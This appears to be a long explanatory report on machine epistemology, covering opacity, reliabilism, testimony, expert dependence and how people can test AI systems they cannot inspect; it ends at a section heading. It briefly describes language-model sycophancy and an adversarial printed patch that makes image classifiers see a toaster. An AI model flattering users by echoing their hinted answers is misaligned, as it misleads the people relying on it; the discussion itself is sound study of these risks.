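# Machine epistemology: how reliance on AI systems changes what humans can know and verify

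## What machine epistemology studies

Machine epistemology studies what, if anything, AI systems know, and how people can gain, justify and check knowledge through them. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, where it comes from and when a person may claim to have it. It has traditionally focused on people who learn by looking, remembering, reasoning and listening to other people. Many people now also get beliefs from AI systems, which don't fit this model well. Often nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can explain why a given input led to a given output.

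Suppose a biologist needs to know the shape of a protein, a chain-like molecule whose folded shape largely determines what it does in a cell. Measuring the shape in the laboratory can take months, so she looks up the prediction of AlphaFold 2, a deep-learning program from Google DeepMind, and plans her next experiment around it. Even if the prediction is right, she cannot say why the chain folds this way, because the program gave her a shape without a derivation. If the prediction were wrong, she would not have caught the mistake. AlphaFold 2 attaches a confidence score to each stretch of the chain, which helps, but the score comes from the same network as the shape, and she cannot tell from the output whether a confident prediction is wrong.

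She does have the program's good track record to go on. Beisbart's (2026) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same program. The program's predictions now cover over 200 million proteins, and a large share of those that researchers have compared with measured data were very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that people are justified in expecting the next prediction to be true or close to it. The biologist is still in an odd position, with good reason to trust the program but no reason of her own to believe this particular shape is right. Much of the field's debate is about how much that should worry anyone.

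### Three uses of the term

"Machine epistemology" has no single settled definition. Writers have used the phrase, or close relatives of it, for at least three different inquiries.

The oldest of them treats machines as the knowers. In the 1990s it was usually called android epistemology. That was the title of a chapter, *Android epistemology* (1992), in a textbook by Merrilee Salmon, John Earman, Clark Glymour and James Lennox, and then of a book of essays, *Android epistemology* (1995), edited by Kenneth Ford, Glymour and Patrick Hayes. The book defines its subject as exploring possible machines and their capacities for knowledge, belief, desire and action. On this view, artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology are one project, in which engineers try out ways of building a mind and psychologists analyze existing ones. An updated edition followed, and Hutton (2007), in a notice also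 titled *Thinking about Android Epistemology*, reports that the editors wanted philosophers to consider minds other than human ones. Paul Humphreys's later notion of "machine knowledge" also treats machines as knowers. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes it as a machine's own point of view on what there is to know.

Models now pass results to one another with no person in between, which has revived the android question of why it should matter whether people can follow a line of reasoning if machines can. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) draws one of its replies from virtue epistemology, the school that explains knowledge by the competence of the knower. On this reply, results that circulate only among machines reach at most an "animal" grade of knowledge, because nobody holds a view of how the results survived selection. The paper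 leaves aside whether a network has beliefs. It claims that the loops people have built so far do not judge their own selection process, but it does not rule out a machine that could, so the claim could stop being true as engineering changes.

A separate line of work in the philosophy of science concerns what machine learning contributes to that field. MCMP's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the research programme of a centre for mathematical philosophy in Munich, includes the question of whether machine learning solves the problem of induction, which is how a finite set of observations can support a conclusion about unobserved cases. Philosophers disagree about whether science needs results that scientists can understand. Bai (2022), in *The Epistemology of Machine Learning*, holds that machine learning produces knowledge even though the product is almost incomprehensible to humans,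 and that the usual demands for interpretability may therefore be misplaced. Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, grants that machine learning does well at prediction, classification and pattern recognition, but argues that scientists still need comprehensible knowledge to ask relevant questions, design interventions and see that one problem resembles another. The two positions are closer than they look, because Bai is concerned with whether a machine's result can count as knowledge, and Boon with what a scientist can do next with a result that nobody understands.

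*Machine Epistemology and Big Data* (Wheeler 2016), a chapter for a handbook on the philosophy of social science, has the exact phrase in its title but does not fit neatly into one category. The preprint's subject headings, which include formal learning theory and models and idealization, place it near the work on machine learning in science. In the abstract, however, Wheeler describes a machine epistemology that can anticipate, predict and intervene in events in people's lives, and asks how the public can enjoy the benefits of such knowledge without its being freely shared.

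Machine epistemology, in the sense that matters to people who rely on AI, studies what they can come to know through it, on what grounds, and whether they can check it. Beisbart calls this inquiry the epistemology of AI and notes that it is not yet an established philosophical field. He distinguishes it from the philosophy of AI, which has traditionally focused more on whether machines have mental states. In *A Sociological Eye on AI*, Solaroli and Garzonio (2026) describe recent social science writing on generative AI as vast, fragmented and "pre-paradigmatic", with several disciplines working in parallel and seldom engaging with one another's work.

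In *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, Ramón Alvarado argues that AI needs an epistemology of its own because designers build it for inquiry, it operates on data, and its operations are things like prediction and analysis. A hammer, by contrast, may help a scientist build a laboratory but is not used in the inquiry itself. Alvarado's argument applies to the biologist, who handed over to AI the step that used to produce the belief.

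*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) makes a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. An epistemology for machines concerns how a robot uses its sensors to know its surroundings, or uses feedback to know that one of its own parts is failing. An epistemology for human-machine teams concerns how people and machines come to know things together and tell one another what state they are in. The rest of this report uses "machine epistemology" in the human-centred sense and discusses the android question only where it affects what people can check.

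### The basic vocabulary

Most philosophers start from the idea that knowing something requires at least believing it, being right, and having *justification*, meaning good grounds for the belief. A nurse who reads 39 degrees off a working thermometer knows that the patient has a fever, but a visitor who guesses correctly does not. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that these conditions are not enough, because a person can meet all of them by luck. In a standard example, someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. They form a true belief about the time, on grounds that are normally good, but do not seem to know the time.

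Philosophers disagree about what counts as good grounds for a belief. *Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain that process. On this view, a poultry worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex with great accuracy but cannot say how she does it has justified beliefs. Opponents hold that the believer must have some access to the reasons for the belief. The choice between these views affects whether a person can be justified in believing a reliable AI system's output without being able to explain how the system produced it.

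Much of what people know comes from *testimony*, or being told. People know their own date of birth this way, since they can't remember being born. Philosophers traditionally list testimony beside perception, memory and reason as a source of knowledge, but they had in mind speakers who can lie, be sincere, or be held responsible for what they say. Whether a chatbot's output is testimony or only resembles it is an open question.

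*Epistemic dependence* means believing something because a source says it, when one does not have the source's reasons or could not assess them. A patient depends on her cardiologist in this way if she takes a heart drug on his recommendation and could not evaluate the clinical trials herself. Such dependence is ordinary, and modern life requires it.

With AI, the source's reasons may be inaccessible to everyone. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person who cannot know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. For example, a forecaster who runs a climate simulation cannot follow its billions of arithmetic operations, so the simulation is opaque to her even though people wrote every line of its code. Philosophers have studied opacity extensively since Humphreys named it, but Symons and Alvarado (2016) argue in *Can we trust Big Data?* that they have neglected how people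 detect and manage errors in software. Error detection matters because a moderately transparent process whose mistakes nobody looks for is much more worrying than an opaque one whose mistakes are easy to catch.

Catching mistakes takes *verification*, which means checking a result without relying on the system that produced it. The biologist verifies her protein's shape by growing a crystal of the protein and measuring it with X-rays. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not verification. Using a second AI model is a doubtful case. It helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's, and two models that learned from much the same text may well share mistakes. The *catch rate* is the share of an AI system's errors that the person reviewing its output detects. If ten of a hundred AI-written X-ray reports contain an error and a radiologist flags seven of the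 ten, her catch rate is 70%.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. A driver shows it when he follows his navigation system onto a closed road, past a closure sign that he could have read but didn't.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to a tool, and a shopping list is a harmless example. It can turn into *deskilling*, the loss of a skill a person once had. The term applies to a pilot who used to land well by hand and lands badly after years of autopilot, but not to a trainee who never learned to land by hand. Telling offloading from deskilling requires a measure of *unaided performance*, or how well a person does a task with no AI available, such as a written exam taken without a chatbot.

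The remaining terms concern how people assess themselves. *Metacognition* is monitoring and assessing one's own thinking, as when a reader notices that they did not understand the last page and rereads it. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. A person can be poor at a task but well calibrated about it, which is fairly safe because they know when to ask for help.

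### Three things that can go wrong

The most familiar failure is that a person accepts a false belief, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a chatbot made up. Such errors do damage, but they can be discovered, in this example when the opposing side looks for the case and doesn't find it. Researchers can also plant mistakes in an AI system's output and count how many the reader misses.

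A person can also hold a true belief without grounds. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) reports a clear example from programming. An AI system recommended vectorizing a piece of code called jacobi-2d, so that the processor would carry out the same operation on several numbers at once. Its explanation was that the change would reduce cache misses, the delays that occur when data is not in the processor's fast memory. The advice was right, since the code did run faster, but the stated reason had nothing to do with the speedup. The paper compares this with the cases that followed from Gettier's article.

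A programmer who took that advice could have checked only half of it. Timing the program shows whether it got faster, but not why. The speedup would probably have made the programmer trust the false explanation more, and the programmer might then have applied it to the next piece of code, where reducing cache misses might not help at all. The practical problem with a true belief that lacks grounds is that it misleads people about later cases, even though it does no harm in the original one.

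*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "Epistemia" for the general condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. Users feel they have an answer without having judged it, and according to the paper this persists even when the system is accurate. That seems right as a description of users, but the paper's further claim that generative systems contain no place where a claim can be tested or withdrawn is too sweeping. AlphaGeometry, for example, which Beisbart lists among AI's successes, couples a language model to a symbolic engine that derives each step by rule.

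A reliabilist can deny that holding a true belief without grounds of one's own is a failure. On this view, the biologist's belief needs nothing further because it came from a reliable process. The programmer's belief is harder to defend, since the code's greater speed doesn't show that the system's explanations are reliable. How well such a belief can be defended therefore depends largely on which output the person relies on and whether anyone has measured its reliability. The grounds for trusting a system's predictions do not automatically extend to its explanations of them.

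The third failure is a decline in a person's ability to tell true answers from false ones. Unlike the other two, it is a change in the person over time rather than a defect in any one belief. Someone whose judgement has weakened may still hold only true beliefs if the AI happens to have made no mistakes.

A decline in the user's own ability to catch errors is the hardest change to see, because no single answer reveals it and the combined record of person and AI looks fine as long as the AI is mostly right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and its user catches 60% of the errors and never rejects a right answer. Then 5 × 0.4 = 2 wrong answers in 100 get through. Over the next two years, the user's catch rate falls to 20%, while a new version of the system makes only 2 errors in 100. Now 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 get through, so the combined record has improved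 even though the user has become worse at catching errors. If she went back to the old system, 4 wrong answers in 100 would get through, twice as many as before.

It is also hard for the user to notice that her judgement has slipped, because she would have to use that same judgement to notice it, and an error she misses feels to her like a correct answer. A gradual decline is even harder to notice. Schneider's *Chatbot Epistemology* compares the spread of chatbots to the story of the frog that doesn't try to escape slowly heating water because it is unaware that the temperature is rising. People who learned their trade with AI also have no earlier level of judgement to compare with their current one.

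None of this is evidence that the decline happens. A claim that a harm is invisible needs more careful handling than the others because it can be impossible to test. A falling catch rate is not proof either, because the errors a better system still makes may be harder to spot, or the user may have stopped looking. The second explanation is automation bias, which might go away once she has a reason to look. To show that people have lost an ability, researchers have to hold the difficulty of the errors fixed, or take the AI away, and measure the same people (or comparable ones) before and after.

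### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish what would count as knowledge or as a failure, and whether the biologist has anything to apologise for, but not how often anything happens. Sociological theory covers how a hospital, a court or a scientific field comes to treat an AI system's output as settled, so that a person who doubts it has to explain herself. Individual cases leave this process out. But sociological claims are often hard to test, and even a persuasive account of how authority could shift doesn't measure how far it has shifted. Formal models are exact but narrower. A model can prove that a decline would go unnoticed given certain assumptions, much as the arithmetic above does, but it can't establish whether those assumptions describe any actual workplace.

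Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, a later difference in unaided performance is hard to attribute to anything else. Researchers can also test calibration directly by comparing participants' estimates of how well they did with their actual scores. However, most experiments last for minutes or weeks, and the decline that people worry about would take years. A drop in performance right after people lose access to the AI may also reflect surprise or lack of effort more than lost skill.

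Studies of professionals at work cover longer periods and real stakes. For example, researchers compared doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after AI came into routine use. But other factors, such as workload or the mix of patients, also change over time, and without random assignment they are difficult to rule out as causes. Surveys can show how often people use AI, how far they trust it and how often they believe they check it. They are close to useless for detecting a decline that respondents have not noticed, but they can show how confident people are, which is informative when compared with a measured score.

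Case reports can prove that a kind of error is possible and show in detail how it happened, including which check failed and who assumed that someone else had done it. They are weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because people can write up only the errors that someone notices, such as a false proof or a program that broke in public.

Another difficulty for all the empirical kinds is that AI systems change faster than studies appear. A catch rate measured on a 2023 chatbot's mistakes may be a poor guide to a system whose mistakes are rarer and of a different sort, so the model and its date matter to every figure. Findings about people should age more slowly, since reviewers' attention and memory don't change as quickly as AI systems do.

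## Philosophical arguments: can people know what they cannot check?

### Hardwig on relying on experts

People believed things they could not check long before computers. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them, but he would not have time to get it for all of them. In some cases he may also lack the ability. He suspects that he could never follow the case for relativity, because he had a losing struggle with freshman calculus.

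Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. Suppose A is an expert who has evidence for a claim and B is a layperson who has none. B may have good reasons to think that A has carried out the inquiry the claim requires, for example because other people in the field recommend her. Then B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this makes B's belief rational, even if B could not do the inquiry, assess A's evidence or understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more.

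He concludes that a rational person sometimes refuses to think for himself. A patient who reads up on his heart condition and then makes his own diagnosis has replaced a better judgement with a worse one. Asking other doctors about his cardiologist is sensible, but then the patient is relying on those doctors too. The patient can still look for signs that the cardiologist is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for a colleague. Laypeople need such clues more than fellow experts, who can test the argument itself.

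Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured some 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

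Much of this applies to the biologist who looks up a protein's shape in AlphaFold 2's predictions. She lacks what B lacks, and she has good reasons to trust her source. But Hardwig also requires the chain of appeals to end with someone who has the evidence, because people cannot establish a claim by passing it along. In the physics experiment, somebody measured each event. The biologist's chain ends with the engineers, who have evidence that the program is usually right but no separate evidence about this protein. B also relied on A because A had conducted an inquiry, and it is odd to say that a trained network conducts one.

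How serious this is depends on whether an expert's word counts as evidence. Hardwig says it does not, because the case for a claim is no stronger after one person hears that another has evidence for it. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects that thesis but keeps Hardwig's point that experts depend on one another. Almassi seems to be right, since a doctor who hears that a competent laboratory found an infection has learned something about whether her patient is infected. If a reliable person's word can be evidence, a reliable program's output plausibly can be too, and the chain can end with the output and the test results that show how much to trust it.

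On this reading, someone who can test an AI system but not look inside it is no worse off than B. Testing replaces the recommendations of A's colleagues, and it may well be better evidence of reliability, because she can ask a program a thousand questions with known answers, and few cardiologists would agree to that.

### Humphreys on opacity

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argues that computers break with this older kind of dependence. He was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He notes that philosophers have nearly always studied human knowledge and treated science as something people do and use. That view no longer fits a growing number of fields, where machines do part of the work better than any person can. People then face what Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric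 predicament" of having to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He sets aside fully automated science and considers only the "hybrid scenario", where people still work with what the machines produce.

Epistemic opacity has a weaker and a stronger form. A process is opaque to a person in the weaker sense if, at a given time, the person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. A microscope is opaque in this sense to a new student, who can fix that by studying optics. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to a person if it is impossible, given that person's nature, to know all of those elements, however much the person studies.

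Humphreys then argues that most computational science is essentially opaque to people, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice. This differs from Hardwig's case, where the 99 physicists could together account for their experiment even though none of them could do it alone. With a large simulation, adding people does not help. Humphreys concludes that these methods push people "away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise".

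Emanuele Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes a further kind of opacity in neural networks, which Humphreys took up in later work and called *representational opacity*. In a conventional climate model, a variable stands for sea temperature because a scientist wrote it that way. In a deep neural network, training produces the internal representations. They are implicit, so people have to infer what they refer to, and often nobody knows how. They are also distributed, which means that many nodes together represent one feature and each node helps to represent many features. Some of the representations may match no human concept, and Humphreys and Alvarado asked whether some might be permanently unknowable.

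This is the background to his idea of "machine knowledge". Scientists can judge and correct what the machine does as long as they can translate it into the terms of their own discipline. If they can't, the machine's point of view may displace theirs.

A process is essentially opaque if people cannot know *all* of its relevant elements, so a process with one unknowable step is as essentially opaque as a process with a billion of them. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which seems closer to how scientists treat their tools.

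A larger problem is that people can judge a result without following the process that produced it. Anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, without knowing how the computer found them. Humphreys himself notes a long-standing dispute over whether the user of an instrument must know what happens inside it to know that it shows something real. Essential opacity therefore prevents a user who can test the system from going through its steps, but still allows her to check it in other ways. However, she has to find out by trying where the system will fail, whereas people who can follow a process can often see this in advance.

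### Ratti's reply, tried on a misleading classifier

Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about how much control scientists still have. He adapts two conditions from a debate about autonomous weapons, in which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked when a person is meaningfully in control of a machine.

*Tracking* requires that a method or instrument respond to the standards its scientific community accepts, and that scientists can establish this. *Tracing* requires that at least one scientist can understand, in the discipline's terms, how the method or instrument reached its outcome. Ratti illustrates both with the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory procedure for copying DNA. Biologists check each step against current benchmarks (tracking) and can explain how the steps led to the final result (tracing). The more fully the two conditions are met, the more control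 scientists have. Control does not guarantee success, since scientists can have excellent control over a bad method, but it makes the method's flaws easier to spot.

Ratti first objects to Humphreys that opacity hinders only some goals. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops has to match the parts of a model to genes and processes, and Ratti argues that large machine-learning models make this impossible. Sorting tumours into molecular types does not require that match. The biologist can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measures, so tracking is available for this purpose.

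He also objects that the network's internal representations are only part of the system. People define the problem, choose the data and decide what counts as good performance. For a tumour classifier, *precision* (P) is the share of flagged scans that really show a tumour, and *recall* (R) is the share of tumours that it flags. Engineers often combine the two in one score:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

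In the F-score, β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. If one classifier has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, and another has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, both score 0.64 when β = 1. When β = 2, the first scores 0.78 and the second 0.55. The mathematics doesn't determine β, so in cancer screening somebody has to decide how much worse a missed tumour is than a false alarm.

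Ratti concedes that machine learning also influences the scientists who use it. Because it is better at prediction than at explanation, a field that adopts it tends to drift towards questions of prediction, and scientists may not notice that the tool has changed their aims. He therefore claims that scientists have only partial control.

One of his own examples is a good test of both positions. A network sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer with high accuracy, but it relies on non-medical information in the images. In an invented version of this case, a hospital sends most of its suspected cancer patients to one scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Out of 1,000 scans, 500 show cancer. The mark appears on 450 of those and on 50 of the healthy ones, so a network that responds only to the mark gets 900 of the 1,000 right. At a second hospital, every scan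 carries the mark and 10% of patients have cancer. The same network flags every patient there as having cancer and is right 10% of the time.

Humphreys's account explains why the engineers could miss this. No part of the network is labelled "corner mark", and they cannot read the fault off its internal numbers. But even though the network is essentially opaque, a radiologist who knows nothing about its interior can find the fault if she thinks to cover the corner of a few scans and sees the answers change.

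Ratti classes such cases as failures of tracking, because nobody can establish that the answers respond to medical standards. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about sorting tumours, that agreement with laboratory results is enough for tracking when the goal is classification. By that standard, the network tracks the disease at the first hospital, where biopsies agree with it nine times out of ten. Tracking would also have to require tests on scans that show the mark without the disease, or the disease without the mark. His point about human choices is more convincing. People picked the training scans, so they could have noticed that most of the sick patients had gone through one machine, although they could also have picked the scans without knowing this.

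Ratti's account leads to sensible advice for the user who can only test a system. She should decide what she wants it for and test it against the standards for that purpose. The classifier example shows that she must also include test cases that separate features likely to occur together. Choosing those cases depends more on knowledge of medicine and scanners than on knowledge of neural networks.

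### Track records as grounds for belief

Reliabilists judge a process by how often it gives the right result, even if nobody follows its steps. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed this view for computers in 2018 and called it *computational reliabilism*. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) summarizes their view as saying that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. Support can come from engineers' tests of whether the program computes what it should and matches the world, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. The procedures for testing the simulation are open to anyone with the training, even though the simulation itself stays opaque.

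Defenders of opaque medical AI often compare it to drugs whose mechanisms are not understood. Alex John London observed that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that lithium's mechanism is still uncertain. Alvarado replies in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* that whether an unexplained recommendation is acceptable depends on who gives it and who receives it. A patient may accept one from a doctor, but a doctor who consults a radiologist wants reasons. He also repeats a point from his work with Symons, that good grounds for trusting a method or a person do not automatically apply to a new technology derived from it. A network trained on the diagnoses of excellent radiologists is not trustworthy just because they are. The comparison with aspirin is also weak because aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, while a developer may replace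 an AI model within months, and the new model needs its own track record.

A good test record supports an upper limit on a system's error rate, but only if future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Suppose a user tests a system on 300 scans with known diagnoses and it gets every one right. A system with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing that, so she can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1%. (As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without an error support an upper limit of about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level.) If future scans come from a different population, as the marked scans at the second hospital do, the limit does not apply to them, however large *n* is.

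Symons and Alvarado trace a further limit on testing conventional software to the number of conditional steps, where the program does one thing or another depending on its data. A program with 100 independent two-way branches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Testers therefore have to sample, and a sample can support an estimate of the average error rate but miss the particular paths on which the program fails. A neural network has a different structure, but its errors are no more evenly spread. Imperceptible changes to a few pixels sometimes produce a wrong answer.

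Computational reliabilists know about the problem of new cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the view to a person and an AI system working together. Such a team achieves *complementarity* on a set of cases if it makes smaller errors overall than either the person or the AI alone:

error(team) < min(error(person), error(AI))

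Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as one piece of evidence that the team is a reliable process for a given task. But researchers can calculate it only when they already have the right answers. A doctor does not yet have the right answer for today's patient, so she cannot use this measure to determine whether to rely on the AI, her own judgement or some other source. They also point out that an overall gain can hide losses for a subgroup, and that existing definitions do not specify how well the advantage must survive an update to the system or a change in the cases. They want researchers to report measures such as stability under updates alongside accuracy.

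Better reporting would help, but someone still has to recognize that a new case is unlike the old ones. Philosophers call a general version of this the *generality problem*. Any process belongs to many types, and the types differ in reliability. The network's answer about a patient at the second hospital comes from "classifying scans", which has a good record at the first hospital, and also from "classifying scans that all carry the mark", which is right 10% of the time. A reliabilist has to say which type matters before the user can infer anything from the record. A developer could add software that flags unusual inputs, but that software would also need a track record.

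In practice the user often spots unusual cases herself, by noticing that the patient is much younger than usual or that the image looks odd. Her judgement is therefore part of what justifies her in relying on the system, even on a view that doesn't require her to understand how the system works. If her judgement declined, she would have weaker grounds for believing the output, even if the system remained just as accurate.

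### Whether an AI system can vouch for a claim

When a radiologist tells someone that a scan shows a tumour, she vouches for the claim. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system that prints the same sentence does anything similar. On most accounts, testimony requires a communicative intention, meaning that the speaker intends the audience to take her words as information. In his Virginia Tech master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) presumes that present AI systems have no intentions or other mental states, and so do not testify. He presents this as a reasonable assumption and notes that some philosophers are more optimistic about current systems.

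One response is to change the concepts. Ori Freiman introduced the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony, and Rico Hauswald redefined epistemic authority so that AI systems can count as authorities alongside people. Bell doubts that this helps much, since a person who calls an output AI-testimony still has to find out when to rely on it. He proposes to model AI systems as testifiers, which means reasoning about a system *as if* it were a human speaker and keeping only the conclusions that depend on features the two share. The method comes from Mary Hesse's account of analogy in science. Physicists who model gas molecules as billiard balls, for example, use the balls' motion and collisions and ignore their colours.

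Philosophers have asked whether an expert's judgement should replace a layperson's own reasons or be weighed along with them. Hardwig's argument favours replacement when the expert knows much more. This applies fairly well to an AI system with a strong record on the kind of question being asked, but not if the case for replacement relied on the expert's honesty or her readiness to say that a question is outside her field. Bell mentions another difference, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, known as sycophancy. A user can test for it by asking the same question in two separate conversations, hinting at opposite answers. If the output follows the hints, she should give it little weight.

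The opposing view is that an AI system is an instrument and, like a thermometer, does not vouch for what it reports. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Koskinen discusses, holds that depending on an instrument differs from depending on a person because an instrument has no responsibilities, although the people whose work produced it do. Alvarado's classification of AI as an epistemic technology, something designed for inquiry, fits this view. He adds in *AI as an Epistemic Technology* that if people are to trust such technology at all, they should give it only epistemic trust, not the kind they place in one another. He leaves open whether it deserves even that.

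Neither comparison fits chatbots well. A thermometer measures one thing, so one calibration is enough. A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, and its accuracy on tax law is a poor guide to its accuracy on drug doses. In that respect it is more like an acquaintance, but an acquaintance can be embarrassed by a mistake and may be more careful next time. A user who can test a chatbot but not inspect it is probably best off treating it as an instrument only for the kinds of questions on which she has tested it. Its other answers are more like tips from a stranger, which can be worth following up but need checking.

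### Koskinen on who answers for a result

Whether AI systems can vouch for anything matters a great deal in science, because scientists vouch for their results to one another. Koskinen starts from what she calls the "necessary trust view", which she says is widely accepted among philosophers of scientific collaboration. On this view, scientists must trust their colleagues because they cannot double-check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try. They trust them not to fake data or work carelessly, and to make acceptable value judgments, such as how to trade one risk of error against another. *Trust* here means more than reliance, because someone who trusts can be betrayed and not just disappointed, so scientists can trust only those who are able to take responsibility.

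Instruments used to fit this picture. People who cross a bridge trust the engineers and builders, and a scientist who uses a machine she doesn't understand trusts the people who built it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque instruments don't allow this kind of trust. If nobody can fully grasp how an image classifier works, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it. Scientists then depend on the classifier as they used to depend only on colleagues, but without anyone who can take responsibility as a colleague would. She concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory social epistemology of such science, and that computational reliabilism does not supply one because it addresses reliance but not responsibility.

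Koskinen considers whether the scientist and the AI system might form a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for what it does. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for such agents if the person can monitor the process well enough to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque systems can do this. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a printed patch that made image classifiers label whatever scene it appeared in as a toaster. A scientist will probably notice if the system calls a seagull a toaster, but may well miss a mistake that is just as serious and less obvious. Andy Clark drops the monitoring requirement, arguing that people don't monitor their own memory either. But scientists are supposed to exercise care before adopting a new tool, and Koskinen doubts that they can if neither they nor anyone they trust could fully understand it.

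An obvious objection is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can trace how a physicist came to suspect an error in the data. Koskinen answers that scientists accept a claim only if it has a public justification, which can be quite different from the thinking that led to the claim. An opaque system's output may have no such justification. But she agrees with Eamon Duede that there is no cause for worry when scientists use opaque AI only to suggest hypotheses and then justify them by other means. A machine-made proof that people can check line by line would be an example.

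Koskinen's reply succeeds against the idea that a classifier's output justifies itself, but it leaves more room for tests than she allows. Test results are public, so other scientists can examine how the testers chose the cases and can repeat the tests, even though the results don't show why a particular scan indicates cancer. Her standard of full, informed responsibility may also be too strict. A drug company has to answer for its trials, its labelling and its decision to sell a drug, even if nobody knows how the drug works. Someone at a hospital could similarly answer for the decision to use a classifier, the tests behind it and the kinds of patients it covers. That person could not explain an individual result, and Koskinen is right that this is less than scientists have been used to getting from each other.

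So a user who tests a system herself is justified in relying on it within the range of her tests, but not in trusting it. Reliance may be enough if only she acts on the results. Once she passes them on, her colleagues depend on *her*, and they can reasonably ask what she tested and what she left out.

### Proposals for trustworthy "epistemic agents"

Some AI researchers aim to build systems that merit trust, rather than explain why people should withhold it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can actively shape its information environment and pursue epistemic goals, such as finding things out and avoiding error, without sustained human input. They foresee these agents acting, for example, as scientists that run their own experiments and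 as archivists that decide which records stay easy to find.

The definition avoids the question of whether such systems have beliefs or intentions. Marchal and colleagues think the systems' effects are what matter for ethics and safety. They follow the reliabilists in holding that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth. They propose that a trustworthy agent is demonstrably competent, makes falsifiable claims, and behaves in ways that would count as intellectual virtues in a person. They also want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience.

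Demonstrated competence is a track record and has the same limits as any other. Falsifiability is more useful to someone who can test a system but not inspect it, because it makes her tests easier and more informative. If the system gives a source for each claim, she can check a claim it has never made before, which a record of past accuracy does not let her do. Virtuous behaviour is harder to assess from outside. A system that often admits uncertainty looks modest, but its admissions are useful only if they come at the right moments, which she also has to test. None of these requirements supplies the answerable person Koskinen is looking for, so that person would have to come from the institutions that deploy the agents.

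Marchal and colleagues also worry that critical human review of AI agents may become obsolete, and that agents will increasingly get their information from other agents. Many of the experts in Hardwig's chain would then be machines. If five agents in a row each pass on a correct result 95% of the time, with independent errors that no later agent corrects, the final answer is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A user can measure that figure by testing only the last agent, because her tests run through the whole chain. But if a company replaces its agent, her test results describe the old chain, and she may never hear about the change.

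## Sociological accounts: how AI systems gain authority over what counts as known

Most people never test an AI system to work out how far to rely on it. They rely on it because their employer bought it, their colleagues use it, or its answers read like an expert's. Sociologists of knowledge study how a group comes to treat a source as the one that settles questions. A source can gain this authority without being reliable. European doctors bled patients for centuries, largely on the authority of Galen and other ancient writers, and in the 1840s many doctors dismissed Ignaz Semmelweis's good evidence that washing their hands prevented childbed fever.

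### Earned authority and authority by position

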